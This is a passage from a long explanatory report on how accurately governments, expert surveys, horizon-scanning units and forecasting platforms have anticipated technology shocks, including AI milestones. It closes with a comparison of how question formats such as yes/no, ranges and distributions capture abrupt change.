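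Discussion can also weaken a specialist's warning. The tournament asked what the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2030, and the final forecasts of both the experts and the superforecasters were between $100 million and $180 million, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader who went through the tournament's report noted on the blog that the experts had started much higher and came down after debating with the superforecasters, who moved up only a little. In April 2023, six months after the tournament ended, OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Organisers who want the specialists' warning would benefit from keeping the forecasts the specialists made before the debate.

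## How accurate have governments' long-range technology forecasts been?

Most tournament questions close within two years, but governments often have to plan much further ahead. According to Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), a major American weapons programme takes about two decades to get from concept to first use, and the underlying science may need another ten years before that. The forecasts behind such plans are mostly reports and expert surveys, which rarely state probabilities. A few researchers have graded old forecasts for accuracy.

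### Checking old forecasts for the Pentagon

In 2011 the Tauri Group, an American consultancy that later became Bryce, checked 310 technology forecasts for the Pentagon's research office. It extended the work in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 government, industry and university documents for the larger study, and was able to check 1,055 of them.

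*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of the first study, which tested nine attributes of each forecast. Only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

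A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a 1990 forecast that a device would arrive in 2000 succeeded if the device arrived between 1997 and 2003. Longer forecasts had wider windows, such as 18 years for a thirty-year forecast, but only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38–39% of shorter ones.

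Carie Mullins, who prepared the 2012 study, later applied the same rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead for Open Philanthropy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used 16 documents that the foundation chose, from NASA reports to the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*. They covered population and economics as well as technology. Of the 435 forecasts checked, 152 (35%) succeeded. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded, and forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did about as well as those for ten.

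Two studies from the same firm, using the same rule, found success rates of 14% and 37% for long-range technology forecasts. The choice of documents probably explains most of the gap and also affects the comparison of methods. This table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Average timing error, if the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
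| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 10 years |

All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, an early use of the Delphi method, so the bottom row mostly reflects that study's poor results. Some of its forecasts were for things that already existed. One was that the military would have a light rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, but American troops had been using the bazooka since 1942.

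Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that all the methods beat guessing. That conclusion is sound for the first four rows but not for expert opinion. Mullins tested only whether each method did significantly *worse* than guessing. After Mullins dropped a few extreme misses, the experts succeeded 17% of the time, which is worse than guessing but not by enough to rule out bad luck. The 2012 study's claim that six of eight methods beat a random guess presumably rests on the same test.

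Mullins also recorded whether each event ever happened. Besides the 152 forecasts that came true on time, 96 came true outside the forecast window and 187 had not come true. About a third of the failures were therefore errors of timing, and in the rest the forecasters were wrong about the event itself.

Fye and colleagues had concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and that numerical methods were best at predicting when. In the 2018 sample, experts were worst at both. Only about a third of the events they predicted ever happened, compared with two thirds for numerical trends. Fye and colleagues based their conclusion on experts having the highest *number* of forecasts that came true, which may partly reflect how many forecasts they made.

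### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti reached a much more favorable result. They collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. The sources included a novel by an Army intelligence officer, a news magazine article and a think-tank report. Only one, the Army After Next project, was a government exercise.

Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement counted as true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built and qualified such a system, was selling one, or was using one even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76.

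Kott and Perconti offer two other measures. The forecasts were 81% accurate if a grade of at least 0.5 counts as correct, and 89% accurate if a forecast only had to point to a promising field of research. The 89% includes forecasts of systems that nobody had finished building.

The basic rule was also generous, because a technology that existed before the forecast could still earn full marks. For example, one statement predicted that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles from their guns in the 1980s. On the other hand, Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research succeeds" into "will be available", which penalized careful forecasters. Both men held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending.

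The differences between kinds of technology are more informative than the average. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had found the same pattern in a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributed this to steady trends already under way in computing, as its power rose and its cost fell. If so, these successes show that forecasters can extend a trend, but are weak evidence that they can anticipate technology shocks.

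Kott and Perconti acknowledge a more serious gap in their count, which covers forecasts that came true or failed but not technologies that arrived without being forecast. They consider missing a technology as serious as making a false prediction, because an enemy may have a weapon that nobody predicted.

### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has the longest continuous record. About every five years since 1971, its government has asked experts when they expect hundreds of developments to happen, looking about thirty years ahead. The first survey had 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149. Each survey has two rounds, and the median date from the second round becomes the forecast.

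Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, which runs the surveys, had expert panels grade the first five in 2009. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that around 70% of the topics had come true, fully or partly. The panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because it was often hard to tell when a topic had come true. A topic that came true fifteen years late therefore counts the same as one that came true on time.

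Much of the 70% consists of partial successes. Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

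The 1992 survey's forecasts were fully realised for 10% of its topics, or 68% if partly realised topics count. The panel could be very generous in judging a topic partly realised. For example, the experts expected human effort to bring the Earth's heat budget into balance in 2016. The panel judged this partly realised in 2009, although the planet was still warming.

The fall in full successes, from 28% to 10%, does not prove that the experts got worse, because the topics also changed. The experts expected about 24% of the topics in the first survey to happen fairly soon, but fewer than 2% of those in the fifth. Later surveys also had more topics about a technology coming into wide use, which is harder to judge because it depends on society as well as engineering.

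A survey like this can also influence what it predicts. Cuhls (2016) describes Japanese foresight as an attempt to shape the future, and notes that its link to the government's science policy council grew stronger after 2001. If officials fund a topic because the survey ranked it highly, the funding may contribute to the topic's success, which makes that success weaker evidence that the forecast was accurate.

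### Why none of these percentages is a Brier score

These forecasts can't be given Brier scores because they either stated no probabilities or the grading discarded them. Suppose one person gives each of ten technologies a 40% chance of arriving, another predicts that all ten will arrive, and four do. A retrospective study would grade both as 40% accurate. But the first person was perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.24, while the second gets a much worse 0.60.

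The figures of 14%, 70% and 76% can't be compared with each other because they come from three different grading rules. Tauri required roughly the right date, Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist by 2020, and the Japanese panels accepted any date up to the time of grading. The Japanese figures also count topics that were not yet due as unrealised, which makes that record look worse than it was.

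Each sample also leaves out many forecasts that could not be judged. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that long-range forecasts are often worded too vaguely to judge, and that even precise ones may be hard to check because the data are missing. Tauri's 2012 team could check fewer than half of the forecasts it extracted. Because events that happened are more likely to leave records than events that did not, the forecasts that can be checked probably include too many successes.

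### Right idea, wrong date

The Japanese surveys repeated many topics, so they show how forecasts changed over time. In 1977, the experts expected a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In 1982, two panels forecast 1999 and 2003. The forecasts were 2002 and 2005 in the 1987 survey, 2007 and 2011 in the 1992 survey, and 2023 in the 2009 survey. Each forecast put the goal 14 to 21 years away. AI researchers' dates for milestones also moved later between surveys, perhaps because they too named a number of years that sounded reasonable.

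In the sixth survey, by contrast, the forecast for cloning was too late. Experts expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. They answered just before February 1997, when a Scottish team announced Dolly the sheep, who had been born the previous July, so their forecast was 18 years late. Experts in the 1971 survey were nearly right. They expected cloned laboratory animals by 2000, and researchers in Hawaii reported cloned mice in 1998, 27 years after the survey.

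Yokoo blames the method for the missed forecast, because a median hides the minority who expect a breakthrough and the second round moves participants towards the group's view. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that the second round delayed the expected date by two or three years on about a fifth of the topics. RAND's recent Delphi panel on Chinese lithography would have the same problem if only a few members expected a breakthrough.

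Biology generally moved faster than the experts expected. Experts in the 1992 survey expected 46 life-science topics to be realised after 2010, but panels judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early.

### Right use, wrong technology

Experts often predicted which services people would want but misjudged the technology that would provide them. From 1971 onwards, the surveys described using a network to book travel, search libraries and shop, but never mentioned the Internet. Experts in the 1992 survey instead expected almost every country to have ISDN, a digital telephone service, by 2004.

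Respondents to the same survey expected car navigation to rely on fibre-optic gyroscopes, but drivers ended up using satellite positioning. They also expected large amorphous silicon solar cells to convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 2004. Instead, crystalline silicon cells passed 20% and became the standard product. The panels attributed about 30% of the failed topics from the 1987 and 1992 surveys to a rival technology.

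A 2026 study of transport topics in the Japanese surveys, by Niyazov and colleagues, points to the same difficulty. Alexey Sukharev, a co-author, told HSE University that experts may struggle to judge which of several similar technologies will win commercially, such as battery or hydrogen cars. This kind of error matters a lot to a government choosing a supplier or an export control, and much less to one that only wants to know whether electric cars are coming.

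Nobody has counted the technologies that the Japanese experts left out. The panels graded only topics on the lists, and Yokoo concedes that the surveys may have missed important technologies. A count would need a list of important inventions drawn up by people who had not seen the forecasts.

### The system the National Research Council wanted

A committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, studied the problem of omissions for the Pentagon's research director and the Defense Intelligence Agency. In *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it reviewed three existing forecasting systems. One of them, X2, which the Pentagon had commissioned in 2007, had not yet produced enough data to judge. Another, Delta Scan, produced a forecast that was insightful but "not particularly surprising", mostly about technologies that people already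 understood well. The committee wanted more attention to wild cards, meaning unlikely developments with large effects.

Its second report outlined a system that would run continuously instead of producing one study every few years. According to New Space Economy's *Forecasting Disruptive Technologies and Anticipating Disruptive Innovation* (2026), the system would collect ideas from a wide range of people and turn them into stories about possible futures. Analysts would then work backwards from each future to the steps that would have to come first, a method called backcasting, and watch for signs of those steps. Nobody would have had to predict a date, but somebody would have had to imagine the future in question. A broad enough group might have included the person who thought of the Internet.

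The committee's job was to advise, and no agency appears to have built the whole system. IARPA's later programmes covered parts of it. FUSE searched papers and patents for emerging fields, and ForeST collected probability forecasts through SciCast, but neither programme wrote the stories or worked backwards from them. The federal staff Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed were more interested in tools that track and summarise new technology than in tools that forecast it. Many agencies responsible for watching emerging technologies concentrated on ones already available, because analysts had too much to read and some fields moved too fast to follow.

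## What have horizon-scanning units caught and missed?

Governments set up horizon-scanning units to do the reading that busy analysts cannot. Few governments have checked these units' lists against later events. Health services are the main exception, because they must decide whether to pay for each new treatment, and those decisions leave a record.

### How a unit works

The Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University watches for new medicines on behalf of England's health service. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) describes how its staff gather signals from clinical trial registries, news and press releases, and regular meetings with drug companies. They also check each medicine against a database that the companies fill in themselves.

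They then filter what they find. The Observatory keeps records on medicines that could get a licence within about five years and passes suitable ones to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises whether the health service should pay for them. It sends NICE a short form when a medicine is within three years of launch. If NICE is interested, it gets a full briefing, which used to arrive 17 to 20 months before launch and now arrives up to 24 months before. The Observatory works to these dates because an appraisal takes at least 245 days.

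Units with a wider brief also gather, filter, judge and report, but their judgements are much looser. Analysts typically ask how new a development is and how much it would matter, and they have no later licence application to check their answers against.

### Britain and Singapore

Britain opened its Horizon Scanning Centre inside the Government Office for Science in 2005. Its first products were the Sigma and Delta scans, a collection of nearly 250 short papers on what might happen over the next fifty years. The US National Research Council's committee found the Delta Scan "not particularly surprising".

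In January 2013 the Cabinet Office published a review by Jon Day, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, of horizon scanning across government. According to UK Parliament's *Horizon scanning in Government departments* (2013), Day concluded that Britain had enough resources for the work but needed better structures for directing it and using the results. That July the government started a new programme in the Cabinet Office, and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into it.

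The committee reported in May 2014. Its chair, Andrew Miller, called the programme "little more than an echo chamber for Government views" (UK Parliament, *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views*, 2014). Only civil servants sat on the new bodies, and the programme had no website. Specialists already working in the Government Office for Science had only a marginal role. In July, the Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014) promised to merge the two teams, publish more and ask outside experts to challenge the work.

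These criticisms all concern who took part and where the unit sat. They matter for early warning because a list drawn up only by officials will tend to contain what officials already discuss. But the committee did not mention in its announcement what the Centre had flagged or missed in its first eight years.

Singapore started its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in 2004, after a bomb plot in 2001 and the SARS epidemic in 2003 had taken the government by surprise. The programme belongs to the national security staff in the Prime Minister's Office. Its software lets analysts from different ministries share articles, tag them and look for patterns that no single ministry would notice. Some of its ideas came from the DARPA office that had housed the Policy Analysis Market. Singapore has published little that would help outsiders judge whether the programme's warnings were good.

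### Health technology, the best-measured case

Simpson, Hyde and colleagues carried out the first numerical test of a health early-warning system in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004). England's National Horizon Scanning Centre, the Innovation Observatory's predecessor, had predicted which technologies would have a significant impact. Experts judged the actual impact three to five years later, and the researchers evaluated the predictions like the results of a medical test.

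| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Important technologies that the Centre had flagged | 71% | 36–92% |
| Unimportant technologies that it had set aside | 73% | 64–80% |
| Flagged technologies that proved important | 14% | 6–30% |
| Technologies set aside that proved unimportant | 98% | 92–99% |

The percentages fit a sample of about 120 technologies, of which seven proved important. The Centre would have flagged five of the seven, along with about 30 others that proved unimportant. About six false alarms for every hit may be acceptable when a false alarm takes a few days of an analyst's time and a miss could disrupt a hospital budget.

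A unit that flagged nothing would have been right about roughly 94% of these technologies, compared with 73% for the Centre. Similarly, forecasts of no change often score well in tournaments.

Simpson and colleagues point out that a warning may reduce the impact it predicts, because its purpose is to help the health service control how a technology spreads. Some of the false alarms may therefore have been successes. The study presumably covers only technologies that the Centre had found, since it needed a recorded prediction for each one. It tests the Centre's judgement of those technologies but doesn't show how many important ones the Centre missed.

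Spain's public scanning programme covers health technologies other than medicines. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme identified 338 of them between 2016 and 2023. Of those found through its three main sources (medical news, research papers and industry), 31% later received a full assessment, and the programme had identified each one three years before its assessment. Although 31% is about twice the English figure of 14%, the two figures measure different things. The Spanish network both runs the scanner and writes the assessments, so a flag may have prompted the assessment. The 31% also leaves out technologies that the network assessed without having flagged them.

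Singapore's health agency found 1,703 medical technologies between 2020 and 2023 and assessed 20 in depth. It compared its list with a Canadian agency's list of the top ten trends, and 14 of the 20 belonged to fields on the Canadian list, according to *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (2025). This overlap does not show that either agency was right, because the fields were as broad as "artificial intelligence for diagnostics" and both agencies read much the same literature.

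Much can change after the Innovation Observatory gives a good warning. Khan and colleagues followed the 693 topics it sent to NICE between April 2017 and October 2021. NICE accepted 94% as worth pursuing. By November 2021, NICE had published guidance on 70, while 137 had been suspended or dropped, mostly because the company withdrew its licence application or chose not to submit evidence. Many of the others were still in progress. Khan and colleagues call these late company decisions "wild cards", which are hard to foresee with current scanning systems.

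Medicine is also unusually easy to scan because new drugs leave more records before they arrive than most other technologies do. A new drug spends years in trials that its developer has to register, and it can't be sold without a licence. Most of the medicines that reached published guidance already had a licence for another disease.

### FUSE: searching papers and patents by machine

From 2011 to 2017, IARPA's Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition programme (FUSE) tried to find a similar trail for every field of science. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* states the basic hypothesis that new technical fields leave detectable traces in papers and patents. IARPA's *FUSE PD Slides* (2010) compare existing scans, which took months for one technical area, with a system that would cover all areas in 24 hours.

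The defence company BAE Systems built one of the systems. *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, by Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, describes more than 200 indicators drawn from English and Chinese documents. Some counted how many inventors or companies used a term each year, and others examined the wording. Phrases such as "we used X for" suggest that a technology is mature enough to use, and a term that appears in a patent's legal claims has gained formal acceptance. The system chose a few dozen indicators for each field and combined them in a Bayesian network, which uses each indicator to update the probability that a term will become prominent.

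To test the system, the team gave it only documents published up to a certain year and asked which terms would become much more common in patents three years later. In English patents, 52% of the terms it picked became much more common, and it caught 49% of all the terms that did. For Chinese patents, the figures were 61% and 47%. Users and programme staff had agreed that a useful system should get at least a third of its picks right and catch at least half of the terms that became much more common. BAE's system easily met the first target and narrowly missed the second.

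The strongest indicators measured how fast the use of a term was already rising. Once the team allowed for past usage, no other indicator had a correlation above 0.2 with future prominence. In an illustration using data up to 2007, the system gave "RFID antenna" the highest score of ten computing terms and "quantum computing" a score of zero. The zero may have been an accurate forecast for patents in 2010, but quantum computing was probably the most important of the ten terms for an intelligence agency.

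Dewey Murdick, the programme's first manager, later worked on a larger test at CSET, the Georgetown centre that created Foretell. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, sorted tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities according to which papers cite each other. They then tried to predict which communities would grow exceptionally fast over three years. They scored the predictions with a measure that weather forecasters use for rare events:

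Critical Success Index = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

FUSE's targets of a third and a half correspond to an index of 25%, somewhat better than three-day forecasts of extreme weather usually achieve. In computing, 172 of 3,261 communities grew exceptionally between 2014 and 2017. The method flagged about 258 communities, of which about 111 grew exceptionally. That left about 147 false alarms and 61 misses, so the index was 111 / (111 + 147 + 61), or about 35%. The method met the target in six of nine broad fields and did worst on subjects such as politics and economics.

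These results are good, but "exceptional" growth meant only that a community's share of all papers rose by more than 8% a year, or about a quarter over three years. A field that grew by a quarter counted the same as one that grew fourfold. Among communities with at least 20 papers in 2013, 82% of those that went on to grow exceptionally were already at their highest share ever. The method mostly found fields that were already growing and predicted that they would continue, which is useful for setting a research budget but gives little warning of a sudden change of direction.

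It also failed where early warning would be most valuable. When communities of fewer than 20 papers were included, the index did not reach 25% in any year. The most realistic test could not detect fields that emerged after 2012, because Klavans and colleagues had drawn its communities from papers published up to 2012 and assigned every later paper to one of them.

IARPA reused the idea in ForeST, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre does similar work today. Its Tool for Innovation Monitoring searches research papers, patents and records of EU-funded projects, according to Wikipedia's *Horizon scanning*. The Centre's staff use it to find small clusters of very recent papers, which they publish as weak signals.

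### Did anyone flag chatbots before ChatGPT?

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022, so official scanners had two and a half years to notice what language models could do. The US National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2040*, the government's main public outlook, in March 2021. The report forecast that by 2040 AI "will benefit almost every aspect of life", with examples including health care, safer transport, personalised education and higher crop yields. It also described artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed human understanding, as a future possibility.

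The council was right that AI would matter, but its examples were improvements within separate sectors. An official reading them in 2021 would have had little reason to expect that one program would soon write essays, code and legal letters for the general public. The council also forecast changes over nearly twenty years that partly arrived within two.

Other official work covered part of the subject. The US Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, published a short briefing on deepfakes in February 2020. Its briefing on generative AI came out in June 2023, more than six months after ChatGPT. CSET tested GPT-3's ability to write disinformation and published the results in May 2021, but CSET is a university centre that studied AI full time, while a general scanning unit has to cover every field.

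The automated scans are easier to test because they produced ranked lists on fixed dates. For 2014, Klavans and colleagues list the ten computing communities that their method ranked as most likely to grow. Eight grew exceptionally, including the internet of things, whose share rose by 55% a year. Deep learning isn't among the ten, although it had transformed image recognition two years earlier. It may have been further down the list of about 258, or the method may have grouped its papers into older communities.

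Their forecast from 2018 data, published in April 2020, ranked generative adversarial networks, which create realistic images, first. Convolutional neural networks for recognising images came third, and few-shot learning, or learning a task from a handful of examples, came ninth with only 53 papers. The closest entry to a chatbot was word embedding, a way of representing words as numbers, in tenth place. The method caught the growth of image generation, but the forecast had no entry for large language models when it was published, a month before GPT-3 appeared.

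FUSE's hypothesis may explain why. GPT-3's main advance was its size, and it appeared in the scientific literature as a single paper from a company that published little. A method that counts papers detects a technology once many people are writing about it. Klavans and colleagues also ranked each community's leading institutions by number of papers, which would favour Google and Tsinghua University over a small laboratory with one very large model.

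### Can anyone score a list without probabilities?

In November 2008, the National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2025*, which described how a new and highly contagious respiratory illness might start a pandemic before 2025, perhaps in China or Southeast Asia. When Covid-19 spread in 2020, newspapers reported that American intelligence had predicted it. But the council had said only that a pandemic could happen, without giving a probability. A forecast of 5% would have earned a Brier score of 0.90 and a forecast of 60% a score of 0.16, where lower is better. If no pandemic had come, nobody would have counted the passage as a mistake. Critics of horizon scanning object that a long enough list of possibilities will contain almost anything that later happens.

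Foresight practitioners reply that prediction was never the purpose. Pérez-Ortiz (2024) argues in *From Prediction to Foresight* that foresight explores several possible futures so that society can make responsible choices today, and that a single prediction can close off options. On this view, a unit succeeds if it leads a ministry to ask a question it would otherwise have ignored, even if the development the unit flagged never happens.

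The reply is reasonable, but it is a different claim, which can also be tested. A unit could record which questions its lists prompted and what officials did about them. Without such a record, a useless unit could give the same reply as a good one.

Ratings make horizon scans only a little easier to score. In 2024 the Canadian government's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, published *Disruptions on the Horizon*, a list of 35 possible disruptions, with ratings from several hundred people of the likelihood and impact of each. The top entry was that people would be unable to tell what is true. No date or measurement could settle whether that has happened, so its likelihood rating can't be scored.

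The English health study suggests a simpler remedy. Its scanners recorded a dated judgement on each technology, without probabilities, and Simpson and colleagues could still count hits, misses and false alarms. A national unit could do the same if it also kept a record of the items it rejected, and if people who had never seen its lists later decided which technologies had mattered.

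## Which question formats caught abrupt change, and which missed it?

To score its own warnings, a unit has to turn each one into a question with a checkable answer. Question-writers mostly choose among seven formats, each of which represents a technology shock differently.

| Format | What a shock looks like in the answer | A case from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no by a date | A low probability, followed by a Yes | Partly caught: the RAND platform's crowd gave 24% to a Chinese language model reaching the top three, two months before one did |
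| Fixed ranges | The outcome lands in an end range | Size hidden: the Americas' share of chip revenue jumped to about 31%, but the top range was "28% or more" |
| Full distribution over a number | The outcome lies far out in a tail | Missed, but measured: forecasters expected 12.7% on the MATH benchmark, and the best system scored 50.3% |
| Date of first arrival | The event comes before almost every date anyone gave | Missed: days before Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the central Metaculus estimate for one was 2035 |
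| Linked or conditional questions | One probability jumps and others move with it | No case: SciCast's public record shows no shock passing through its links |
| Question cluster | Several measures leave their trends together | False alarm: Foretell's crowd expected US–China trade to fall far below its trend |
| Open call for questions | Somebody names a development that no question covers | Named, without a probability: *Global Trends 2025* described a pandemic in 2008 |

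### Yes/no questions and ranges

A yes/no question gives an official one number to watch, but somebody has to choose the threshold and the deadline in advance. Polymarket, a big public exchange like Kalshi, has contracts on whether a quantum computer will work out the private key of an existing Bitcoin address. In June 2026 they implied a 3% chance by the end of that year and 16% by the end of 2027, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. The difference implies a 13% chance that it happens during 2027, which a single deadline would not show. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the market's timing was probably too optimistic.

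Richard Borghesi, who researches prediction markets, warned in the same article that a price may reflect how a contract is worded. If a machine broke a slightly weaker code, the answer to this question would still be No, even though any intelligence agency would be alarmed. Asterisk judged the public AI markets, which had about $25 million in bets, too low in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. One reason was that weekly markets, such as Kalshi's on the best AI model, cover too short a period to inform a decision.

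A question split into ranges gives a rough probability distribution. Kalshi's daily markets on a city's high temperature, for example, might have ranges running in small steps from "81°F or lower" to "90°F or higher". Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, combined the prices into a single forecast. After the first hour of trading, its error was about 10% smaller than that of the best single public weather forecast. Open-ended ranges do little harm in these markets because tomorrow's temperature is rarely far from what people expect. But a technology question may stay open for a year or more with its original ranges.

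Markets with several outcomes may also be harder to forecast. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, analysed 1,141 resolved markets on Hypermind, which hosted Steinhardt's AI contest. Forecasts beat equal odds by 50% in yes/no markets and by 38% in markets with three or more outcomes. The two groups covered different events, though, so the gap may not be due to format. Only 4% of the markets, or about 46, covered science, technology or health.

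### Distributions and dates

With a full distribution, forecasters can put probability on any value, however extreme. The most successful numerical forecast was of Covid deaths. On 17 March 2020, when the world had recorded fewer than 10,000 deaths, Good Judgment's forecasts implied a midpoint of about 2.5 million by the end of March 2021. The eventual count was 2,818,245, according to Penn Gazette's *Getting It Righter*. The World Health Organization had already declared a pandemic, so the forecasters anticipated the size of the shock but not its arrival. A government could still have used the forecast to plan for something much worse than seasonal flu.

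Asking when a technology will first arrive works well if it will probably come eventually, but people quote the median. A separate Metaculus question on when AI would solve a Millennium problem had a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance before 2030. Someone who read only the median would have expected most of a decade to prepare and overlooked the need to plan for a much earlier arrival.

Date questions can also distort the record. A question about when something will first happen closes as soon as it happens, but stays open if the forecast date passes without the event. Scoring only the closed questions therefore tends to make forecasts look too late, even if they were right on average.

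### Linked questions, clusters and open calls

Linking questions is useful in a shock because one surprising result should immediately change other forecasts. *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks* describes pilot markets that combined two quantities, and the participating climate scientists and meteorologists adapted to them quickly. It proposes a long-range market on greenhouse-gas concentrations and global temperature together. If the temperature forecast rose but the concentration forecast didn't, readers could tell that traders had changed their minds about how sensitive the climate is. A market that paired computing power with benchmark scores could similarly help distinguish a jump in scores due to spending from one due to a better method.

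A conditional question is scored only if its condition occurs, so a question about what follows a breakthrough with a 5% chance will go unscored 95% of the time. Metaculus has tried conditional questions, and Asterisk reports serious technical barriers for the forecasters.

Question clusters are designed to help with events too rare to score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shock has a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. Some indicator appears 60% of the time when a shock is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't, so each sighting triples the odds. One sighting raises the chance of a shock to 14%, two independent sightings raise it to 32%, and three independent sightings raise it to 59%. Organisers can score forecasts of the indicators within months, even if the shock is years away. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) defends short-range tournaments partly on this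 ground, and suggests that small clashes in the South China Sea could be early signs of a much larger war.

The 60% and the 20% are the weak point, because they are somebody's judgement about what precedes a shock, and tournaments do not normally score that judgement. Foretell treated falling US–China trade as a sign of rising tension, but trade then rose roughly in line with its trend while tension stayed high. Indicators also tend to move together, so seeing a second one usually adds less evidence than seeing the first.

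Only an open call can reveal a subject that nobody had thought to ask about, and what it reveals depends on where people look. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had a program write questions from 2,500 texts, 2,000 of them news articles. They kept 1,499 questions and sorted them into twelve subjects. Only one subject, commercial space launches (58 questions), was mainly about a technology industry. They acknowledge that starting from the news favours current affairs over science and technology. People who write questions from the same news would presumably have the same bias.

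These comparisons rest mostly on single cases. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to polls, teams and markets, but all the groups answered the same questions. AI Impacts came closer to testing format in its surveys of AI researchers. It randomly chose some to give the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others to give the probability by a given year. The second wording produced later dates. Milestones in the 2022 survey mostly arrived earlier than forecast, so the first wording would presumably have been closer, but this is weak evidence about which wording would give better warning of a sudden jump. None of the projects randomly assigned formats to technology questions and then compared how each group handled a shock, so any ranking of the formats is an inference.

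### One benchmark in three formats

The jump on the MATH benchmark, from 6.9% to 50.3% in under a year, shows how much of forecasters' beliefs a question format can leave out. As an illustration, the table shows how the crowd's beliefs would look in three formats if its distribution had been lognormal (a bell curve in the logarithm of the score), with a median at its central forecast of 12.7% and a 10% chance of a score above 20%.

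| Question | The crowd's answer | If the best score is 20.1% | If the best score is 50.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the best score pass 20%? | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Under 10%, 10–15%, 15–20%, or 20% and above? | 25%, 43%, 22%, 10% | Top range | Top range |
| What will the best score be? | Median of 12.7%, with the whole curve | A surprise of about one in ten | A surprise of about one in 20,000 |

In each of the first two formats, a rise of 13 points and a rise of 43 points produce the same answer and the same Brier score, 0.81 for the yes/no question and 1.11 (on the original 0-to-2 scale) for the ranges. An official who learned only that the answer was Yes could not tell whether AI had improved a little faster than expected or several times faster. The forecast would have been equally uninformative beforehand, because nobody can work out the chance of a score above 50% from a 10% chance of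 a score above 20%.

The distribution and a suitable score both distinguish the two outcomes. The logarithmic score depends on the height of the distribution's curve at the actual result. That curve is about 2,000 times lower at 50.3% than at 20.1%, so the crowd scores far worse on the larger jump.

Extra ranges, such as 20–40% and 40% and above, would also have helped, but scores had been rising slowly, so a question-writer in 2021 had little reason to add them. Distributions depend on design too, since Hypermind's software limited how wide they could be. Benchmarks also have a ceiling. Once AI systems score 94%, as they had on FrontierMath by September 2026, no question about the score can show another large jump. Measures without a ceiling, such as METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete, avoid this problem.

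### Telling 5% from 1%

A yes/no question also gives forecasters very little reward for recognising that a rare event is possible. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 1%. By the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, (f − p)² + p(1 − p) for a forecast f and a true chance p, the first forecaster expects 0.0475 and the second 0.0491, a difference of 0.0016.

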